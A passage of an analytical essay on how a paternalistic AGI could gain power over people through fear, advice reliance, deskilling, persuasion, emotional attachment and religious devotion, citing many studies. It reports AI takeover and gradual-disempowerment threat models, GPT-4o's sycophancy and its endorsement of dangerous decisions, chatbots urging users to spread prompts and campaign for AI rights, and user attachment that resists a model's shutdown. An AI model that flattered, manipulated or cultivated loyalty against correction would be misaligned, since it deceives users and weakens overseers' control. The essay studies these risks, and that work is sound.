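Fear also makes the information that a well-meaning ruler needs from day to day less reliable. Suppose half the households on a flood plain want to leave and half want to stay. Those who want to leave say so, but 80% of those who want to stay are frightened and also say they want to leave. The AGI hears that 90% of households want to leave, but only 56% of those households mean it. If it knew how common the lying was, it could estimate how many households wanted to leave, but it still wouldn't know which ones. If everyone who wanted to stay lied, the AGI would learn nothing from the answers.

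### A ruler that needs no cooperation

The strongest objection to all this is that it describes rulers who depended on people. A king needed farmers to feed his army, clerks to collect his taxes, and soldiers to fire on his orders. Any of them could work slowly or refuse. The rulers Levi describes bargained with taxpayers because they needed revenue. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this check, because anyone who wanted to seize power could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about states in general.

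In the model, an AGI could escape the need for consent in two ways. It could raise p until l no longer mattered. With a cheap camera on every ditch and software monitoring them constantly, detection would be close to certain, and a penalty of 10 would make every household comply even if they all despised the AGI. Or it could remove c by sending a robot to clear the ditches, so that households had no work to refuse. Robots could also patrol the levee against people with spades and investigate the faulty pump, so the loss of volunteers and the threat of sabotage would matter much less.

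This argument is hard to answer as far as labour goes, but intelligence alone would not free an AGI from needing human workers. Until robots can do most physical work and repair one another, the AGI would depend on electricians, truck drivers and miners, who could go on strike. That dependence might last for years or only for months. People would have the most bargaining power early on, and any promises they extracted would have to hold after they had lost it.

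The argument also works better for a ruler that wants ditches cleared than for one that wants people to live well, because much of what is good for people is something they have to do themselves. An AGI could have a robot cook a man's dinner, but he would have to make up with his brother or learn the cello himself, and the experiments suggest that control harms this sort of effort most.

### Why a kind ruler still needs honest answers

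A ruler that did not care about people could ignore what they thought once it no longer needed their work, but a benevolent one would still need to know, unless it was certain of its own list of what is good for them. The robot in the off-switch game, for example, would learn nothing by waiting for a person's decision if she said yes only because she was frightened.

Even mild punishment can have this effect. Pilots in the United States must hold a medical certificate, a rule meant to protect both them and their passengers, and they can lose it if they report certain conditions. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots in a 2022 study, and 56% said they had avoided seeking health care for fear of losing the certificate. About 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so the true figures may be lower.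 Those who kept quiet did so because a regulator meant to protect them would have acted on what they said, even though it wasn't threatening them with prison.

A paternalistic AGI would give people the same reason to keep quiet. If a widow on the flood plain admits that she is scared at night and can't manage the stairs, the AGI may have her moved out of her home. She might want help with the stairs, but it is safest for her to tell the AGI that everything is fine.

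The AGI could try reading her messages and measuring her pulse instead of relying on her answer, and this would catch some lies. But people who know that a ruler reads their messages write them accordingly, and a racing pulse doesn't show whether she would rather be frightened at home or calm somewhere else. Kuran also argued that when nobody voices an opinion in public, people gradually lose the arguments for it and may stop holding it in private. Even an AGI that could see into every mind might then find agreement that its own rule had produced.

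All of this gives a benevolent AGI a good reason to let people speak without fear. It gives the AGI a weaker reason to do what they say, because the AGI could keep a promise never to punish an honest answer and still move the widow for her own good. But she was afraid of being moved, so she has reason to be candid only if the AGI will not use her answer to overrule her. To get the truth from her, the AGI would have to give up some of its power to override her.

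## Relying on AI advice and handing over decisions

An AGI that promised never to overrule anyone could still end up running the town on the flood plain, because people might do what it advised. Suppose the town's water engineer decides every evening which pumps to run, and the AGI sends her a recommendation. At first, she works out her own answer and compares the two. The AGI's answers are usually better, so after a few years she copies them without looking at the river gauge. When she retires, the council doesn't replace her. Nobody ordered her or the council to defer to the AGI, and they had sensible reasons to do so at each step.

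### Early experiments on machine advice

One experiment suggests that she might never start copying. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical formula make forecasts, then asked everyone to stake their pay on either the formula or a human forecaster. People who had watched the formula were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, so one flooded cellar might end the AGI's influence.

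The same researchers soon found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. In one experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), about a third of participants chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters chose it when they could adjust them a little. An engineer who could turn each pump up or down by one notch might happily accept the AGI's settings, although the AGI would still make nearly all of the decision.

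Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested people who had not just seen an algorithm fail. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could revise their guess. They moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30% if they thought the same advice came from other people. Professional forecasters relied less on advice from algorithms than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

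People showed much stronger trust in an experiment with a robot. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just watched it get lost. The study was small and took place in a university building, where people may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Still, it suggests that people who are frightened and short of time may forgive a machine's mistakes.

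### When checking stops being worthwhile

The engineer can stop checking the AGI's work without trusting it blindly. Suppose a wrong setting takes her ten hours to clear up, and a check takes half an hour. While she is still good at her job, a check catches 80% of the AGI's errors. The table shows how many hours she loses on an average evening.

| AGI's error rate | Errors she catches | Hours lost if she checks | Hours lost if she doesn't |
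|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

When the AGI is wrong one time in ten, checking its answers saves her time. Once it is wrong only one time in twenty, accepting its answers and fixing the occasional mistake takes her less time. This is a reasonable choice, but it gives her less practice at spotting errors. If she ends up catching only 40% of errors and the AGI then gets worse again, checking no longer saves time, and she loses an hour an evening instead of the 0.7 hours she lost before. She may not notice the change, because she isn't checking.

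When the stakes are higher, so that a mistake would be as bad as losing a thousand hours, a skilled engineer should check as long as the AGI is wrong more than once in 1,600 evenings. The town could also pay someone to check a random sample of recommendations, which would cost little and show whether the AGI was getting worse. Without such an arrangement, each town that uses the same AGI has a reason to leave the checking to the others.

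People often fail to catch chatbots' mistakes. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult, and secretly arranged for it to get some puzzles wrong. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy when the researchers paid people for being correct and told them how they were doing.

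The early finding that people readily take a machine's advice seems to hold for chatbots. People seem less put off by a chatbot's errors than by those of earlier algorithms, perhaps because the errors are harder to see. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true outcome after each forecast, whereas a chatbot's mistake comes with a fluent explanation and often nobody corrects it. People may still turn against an AI whose mistakes cause visible damage.

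### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from Polish hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the hospitals introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so changes in workload or in who came for examination could explain part of the fall.

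Randomised studies of learners support the same conclusion. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that practising maths with an ordinary chatbot lowered marks by 17% once the chatbot was taken away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

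These studies measured skill over minutes, weeks or months, so they can't show what would happen to a society after thirty years. They do suggest that an AI's design matters. An AGI could ask the engineer for her own answer before showing its recommendation, and she could run the pumps alone one week a month. Similarly, in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of autopilot was eroding their skills.

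Losing some skills does little harm. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. According to the paper, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values. It is probably fine for the engineer to forget how to work out pump settings by hand, as long as somebody can still tell when the settings are wrong.

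### When refusing becomes expensive

Up to this point, the engineer could go back to doing the work herself after a few difficult months. That gets harder as other people adjust to the AGI. The college stops teaching pump control because nobody hires for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop paying to develop a human skill once they expect a machine to replace it, making the replacement more certain. The council sells the old gauges. Neighbouring towns let the AGI coordinate their pumps every minute, so a town that sets its own by hand now sends water into its neighbours' streets.

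The engineer also has reason to obey the AGI to avoid blame. If the town floods after she overrides its recommendation, she will have to explain herself to an insurer, whereas following it is what any careful engineer would have done. She may therefore follow advice she thinks is wrong, even though the AGI has not threatened her.

A council could prevent some of this by law. It could protect engineers who override the AGI if they record their reasons at the time, keep the gauges, and run the system without the AGI for a few days each year. These measures cost money, and the case for spending it looks weakest after many good years, when the town depends most on the AGI.

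### What a million and a half conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* is so far the largest study of how people hand decisions to an AI. Researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three things that could happen to a user:

- *Reality distortion*: the user comes to believe something false, for example because the AI confirms that the neighbours are spying on them.
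- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands over a moral judgement, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the AI make decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a breakup message that it wrote.

The researchers rated the potential for each because they could seldom see what users really valued or did next. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in ten thousand. At these rates, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

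Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. The higher rate for personal matters is surprising given older studies, cited by Logg and colleagues, in which people preferred friends to recommendation software for choosing books, films and jokes. Many people now ask a chatbot whether to end a relationship and what to say when they do, and some users asked whether to shower or eat first.

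In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret, but higher than average when they had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its AI to win approval could therefore make this problem worse without meaning to. However, the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering behaviour.

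A transcript is weak evidence of harm. A user who asks for a script may have thought about the message for a week, and one who regrets sending it may never come back to say so. The researchers found clear signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. They regard these figures as lower bounds. Their classifier was also imprecise. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case rated as moderate would count as within one level.

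The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. The AI may have changed, users may have become more trusting, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Citizens are supposed to decide for themselves how to vote, and some Americans asked chatbots for help with that decision in the 2026 primaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude's maker has a rule against steering voters, and Claude declined at first. But when she asked it to find progressive groups' recommendations and help her vote strategically, it advised her to choose the sitting mayor, Karen Bass, over another candidate.

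These voters used chatbots mostly to save time. One Californian faced 61 candidates for governor and finished his ballot in under half an hour. A man in Baltimore said he had spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote and only one hour this time, including checking some of the chatbot's links. A Georgia Republican asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate and got a name, though he felt lazy and wasn't sure that everything was correct.

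These people may have been no worse informed than they would otherwise have been. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that most voters were never going to spend hours researching. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. Those who used a nonpartisan chatbot were more likely to say they would vote, and felt warmer towards the other party's supporters.

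Most voters still get their political information from sources other than chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for friends, family or colleagues. In Britain, the AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election.

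Even a small share of voters consulting chatbots could matter, because many of them use the same few systems. Friends give bad advice too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out. If 15% of voters consulted chatbots and a shared bias changed one in ten of their votes, 1.5% of all votes would change, enough to decide a close race. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, campaign strategists have started publishing more material online in formats suited to chatbots, such as bullet points.

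### How small decisions could add up

A voter who saves 19 hours by relying on AI advice loses very little, and so does an engineer who trusts an AI and stops checking the pumps. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that many such choices could leave humanity with no real influence over its future, even if no AI disobeyed anyone or sought power.

Rulers who need workers have to treat them tolerably well, and Kulveit and colleagues extend this point to economies and cultures, which also depend on human work. AI that did the work better would remove that dependence. People would also have less money and leverage, which would weaken the influence they exert deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. Competition makes it hard to avoid handing decisions to AI. A firm that has a person approve every decision loses customers to one that doesn't, and governments face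 similar pressure from rival states.

If people lose influence in the economy, they can't easily make up for it through the state. The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them for taxes. Voters might still elect politicians who relied on AI advisers to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

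*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would, because somebody will own the machines and collect the income. The leaders of a few states and companies could also ask honest AI advisers where things were heading, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as a small group seizing control or an AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe.

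Formal ownership may also protect people less than is assumed in the notes. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has no say in how the government spends them. But British kings lost their powers partly through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of losing power without anyone noticing.

The notes also raise the question of whether handing over decisions is bad at all. The basic case for a paternalistic AGI is that people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-meaning AI might govern so much better that keeping it out would be a grave mistake. But a population that has stopped checking the AI's decisions is badly placed to find out whether it does govern better.

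Another objection is that people would notice a slow decline and react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out conflict and organised resistance. He is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. If half the town lost their jobs to the AGI in one year, they would protest. The objection is weaker in the engineer's case, because each step made her life easier and she had nothing to protest about.

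Good AI advisers might help people coordinate before it is too late. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors doubted that this would be enough, even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. He imagined small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace or find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. He was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent together, and nobody has evidence from AIs that capable.

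### Whether anyone chose it

The engineer's first decisions were voluntary, since nobody threatened or deceived her and she could have gone on checking. Her successor, if the town had one, would have no gauges, no training and an insurer waiting for an explanation, so he could refuse the AGI's advice only in theory. A child who grows up in the town never chose the arrangement.

The engineer agreed to save half an hour an evening, and many other people made similar bargains, but she did not agree to the overall result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The town might also keep control of small matters, such as the colour of the pump house, while losing it over large ones, such as whether the river should flow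 through the meadow.

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* imagines the end of this process under an AGI that really wants the best for people. He compares it to a conservatorship, a form of legal guardianship. People could submit, or make their own decisions and get worse results. Krook thinks deciding for oneself would then become illogical. But he also holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, and if so, it would be logical to accept worse results to keep it. The two claims fit together better if people weigh one decision at a time. Someone who lets the AGI choose dinner gives up almost no autonomy, and the same is true of each of the next thousand choices, so no single decision seems worth keeping.

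A benevolent AGI would presumably foresee this, and could warn the engineer that she was losing her skill and offer to let her practise. If she said she would rather go home early, it would have to either let her become dependent or withhold its recommendations so that she had to work out the answers herself. Withholding them against her wishes, for her own good, would also be paternalistic.

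## Persuasion and emotional attachment

The water engineer handed her decisions to the AGI because it was better at running pumps. An AGI could also win people over directly, by persuading them to agree with its plans or by becoming a companion they would hate to lose.

### Why chatbots persuade

Suppose the AGI is trying to persuade a fisherman on the flood plain to vote for closing the town. It could give him dozens of facts, tailor its case to what it knows about him, or keep talking longer than any neighbour would. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that AI systems would be good at persuasion partly because they have "unlimited social stamina". They could also draft many replies and send the most persuasive one.

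The best-supported explanation for conversational AI's persuasiveness is the number of facts it supplies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted it by 8.3 points. Appeals to people's moral values had a smaller effect than either.

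Tailoring added less than half a point on average, but the models had only a short account of each person's opinion and, at most, a few details such as age and party. An AGI that had known the fisherman for twenty years might gain more from tailoring its arguments to him.

Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and had the persuader send the highest-scoring of at least twelve replies. This added 2.3 points for freely available models, and made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. The models that gained most from persuasion training also made more factual claims, so the training may have worked largely by increasing the number of claims.

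### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

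| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically reliable, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters beat the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

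The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The restricted AI still kept people talking for longer than the debaters did, so longer conversations alone can't explain the unrestricted AI's lead.

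In the last experiment, each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

### How long it lasts and whether it is true

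These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the donors gave.

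The fading of persuasion protects people less when a decision is hard to reverse. If the AGI talked to all of a town's residents the day before a vote and the bulldozers came the following week, it would hardly matter if the residents changed their minds months later. The AGI could also repeat the conversation every week, though it is an open question whether this would keep the effect going.

The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were false, compared with an average of 16%. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Models told to make things up were no more persuasive, though that instruction only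 slightly raised their share of false claims.

A well-meaning AGI could therefore perhaps be both honest and very persuasive. It would have to check its own claims, because its listeners probably wouldn't catch its errors. In the contest with experts, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

### From agreement to obedience

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The methods that changed opinions most were different from those that won the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people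 to sign, although it still worked.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AGI might therefore need one method to convince the fisherman that the town is unsafe, and another to get his neighbour, who has thought so for years, to start packing.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away part of a pound they had just received. Leaving the river would cost the fisherman his home and his work. Obedience also means doing what the AGI says next time, even when he is not convinced. If the AGI has to persuade him each time, he can still refuse. These experiments make it plausible that an AGI could win a close referendum, but they are weak evidence that it could govern a town by talking to people.

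### Emotional use of chatbots

An AGI might gain more influence through affection than through argument. For example, a widow who is frightened at night could talk to it until she falls asleep. After a year of this, she might do what it asks because she is fond of it, whatever she thinks of its reasons.

In a February 2026 survey of American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 10% already used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The share using them for emotional support or advice was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

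The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that surveys people around the world about AI, reports much higher figures than Pew's. In its *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 67% used AI for emotional support at least once a month and 15% did so daily. The two organisations asked different questions in different countries, and CIP collected answers through an AI-based online system, which may have attracted people who already liked AI. Pew's figure is more reliable for the United States. Neither survey measured how attached people were.

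People can use chatbots for comfort without approving of it. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of Americans thought chatbots hurt people who used them for loneliness more than they helped, while 19% thought the opposite. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most for support, thought they did more harm than good.

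### Defending an AI against its maker

Some users became attached enough to GPT-4o to campaign for it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and acknowledged that some preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The protests were larger this time, but the company went ahead with the retirement.

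*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first wave. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, often as grief for a friend, and 13% described relying on the model for work. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote that Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

Many users were also angry that OpenAI had decided for them. One compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but about half of them also talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. The users accused the company of paternalism and defended the AI. But GPT-4o had never taken anything away from them, so the protests don't show whether people would forgive an AI they loved if it did.

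The campaign to keep the model lasted for months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only 2% of posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives.

Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Users in China wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, which had invested in OpenAI, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* (2026). ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a vigil at which about thirty people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's headquarters.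 By October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures, and some campaigners were asking only that OpenAI promise not to delete the model.

These users were a tiny share of ChatGPT's total, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, yet they kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern, because it leads users to oppose a model's withdrawal. An AGI that comforted half the town every night would have far more defenders, and it could ask them for help. If the council found a dangerous fault in it, the people who loved it might be the first to object to switching it off.

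### Loyalty through flattery

Part of GPT-4o's appeal may have been sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing. Training a model on users' ratings can encourage flattery if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. ITHome reports that after an April 2025 update, which OpenAI later withdrew, GPT-4o went along with even plainly dangerous decisions.

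The harm could be serious. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026) reports that several lawsuits over GPT-4o, including wrongful-death claims, were still in court when OpenAI retired it.

Suppose the AGI tells the widow every night that she is brave and right to stay in her house. She may come to prefer it to her son, who keeps sending her the flood map. But when the river becomes more dangerous and the AGI tells her to leave, it has to contradict a year of its own praise. She may feel that something colder has replaced her friend. Some GPT-4o users felt much the same about GPT-5, and one of them wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

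Flattery can also make people surer of what they already think. In CIP's surveys, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% felt less certain. Some may have had good reason, since an AI can also supply evidence for a true belief. But if the widow's certainty comes from praise, the AGI has made her mind harder to change.

A nurse can be kind to a patient while telling him to stop smoking, and an AGI could comfort the widow while telling her from the first night that the house is unsafe. She might take the warning better from a friend than from an official. OpenAI already lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, so warmth need not depend on agreeing with people. An AGI that competed with others for users or votes would still have an incentive to flatter them, while one with no rivals would not need to be popular.

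### Telling persuasion from manipulation

An observer may be unable to tell whether an AGI has persuaded someone or manipulated them. One test is whether the person would still agree after learning how the influence worked.

Suppose the AGI gives the fisherman 37 facts in 15 minutes, and he decides to vote for closing the town. He then learns that it drafted a dozen versions of every reply and sent the one most likely to change his mind. If the facts are true and it also told him the best arguments for staying, he may not care, because the AGI's choice of words doesn't change how dangerous the river is. If he learns that a third of the facts were false, or that it left out an affordable plan for a better levee, he would probably change his vote. By this test, the AGI persuaded him in the first case and manipulated him in the second.

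A widow agrees to move because an AGI says it couldn't bear to lose her. She then learns that it chose those words because they work on lonely people, and that it has said the same to four hundred others. If she feels tricked and decides not to move, the AGI manipulated her.

But the widow may want to go anyway. About one in five people in CIP's surveys would rely on an AI's emotional support even knowing that it wasn't "genuine". Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) quotes a woman mourning an AI companion named Marko, which had reminded her the night before that it came from her and was her own reflection. If the widow also knows what she is dealing with and still agrees, the AGI passes the test, even though she may be agreeing only because of the affection it cultivated.

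Honest persuasion can also fail the test. The fisherman may be so annoyed about the dozen drafts that he votes against the move out of spite, even though every fact was true and he had found them convincing. His answer could also depend on who explains the method to him, because an AGI that is good at arguing for the move would also be good at justifying how it argued. Someone independent would have to explain the method before his house is demolished, since he may find it easier to approve of the move once he can't go back.

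The AGI could avoid some of these problems by describing its methods before using them, and it might lose little influence by doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a label would tell the widow only that an AI wrote the message, and she would need to know why the AGI said it couldn't bear to lose her.

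## Religious devotion to an AI

A widow on a flood plain might do what an AGI asks because she is fond of it, while knowing that it is a machine. Her neighbour might believe that it is a god, or that a god speaks through it. If the AGI told the neighbour to move away from the river, she would go because she thought refusing was a sin, and the AGI would not have to argue with her, pay her or threaten her.

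No AI is known to have a large religious following. News stories about AI religion often lump together people who worship an AI they expect in the future, people who revere a chatbot they use now, and established religions that use chatbots to teach. These groups differ a good deal in size and in what they ask of people.

### Worship of a future AI

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. He wrote in its founding papers that the church would develop and worship a "Godhead" based on AI. He reasoned that people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He expected such a machine to take charge of the planet, and hoped it would treat people as respected elders and look after them.

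The church required very little of anyone. Levandowski planned workshops and wanted to fund research, but he held no regular services and had no building. He budgeted for $1,500 in membership fees in 2017. He closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its $175,172 to a civil-rights fund. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people had joined in. This is his own rough figure and is little better than a guess.

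Members of a church that worships a future AI cannot obey it yet, because nobody has built it. For now, they can only argue that people should hand over control peacefully once it exists, which might make a paternalistic AGI's first years easier.

### Reverence for a present chatbot

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting conversations in which the chatbot wrote about spirals, recursion and its own awakening. Adele Lopez collected examples in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay published on LessWrong that September, and found that most involved GPT-4o. The chatbots encouraged users to post texts that would bring out the same character in other people's chats, and to campaign for the rights of AI. Nobody knows how many people took part, because one person can run several accounts, chatbots wrote much of the text, and some users may have been playing a game.

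*Social (Cult)ure* (2026), an opinion piece in the Montreal student newspaper The Link, describes Robotheism as a church that believes in an "Eternal Code" underlying creation and holds that the divine can speak through any material, including computers. Followers use "sacred prompts" to wake the god in their chatbot, which then names them "spark bearers". The writer says the movement is growing but gives no membership figures.

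The same piece claims that these followers have "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis, and offers no clinical evidence. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it, and they consider the person's culture and religion before calling a belief delusional. A man who thinks a divine spirit can speak through software may just have an unusual religion if he sleeps normally, goes to work and sees his friends, but he may well be ill if he stops sleeping, gives up his medication and thinks a chatbot has chosen him alone to save the world.

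Confusing religious devotion with mental illness would be dangerous under a paternalistic AGI. A ruler that is allowed to treat sick people without their consent gains power by deciding who is sick. Soviet psychiatrists locked up dissidents after diagnosing them with "sluggish schizophrenia", and an AGI could do the same to people for believing in it or for refusing to.

### Chatbots in established religions

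*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites other people's reports that millions of people use chatbots that pose as spiritual guides or deities. Using such a chatbot is not evidence of devotion to it.

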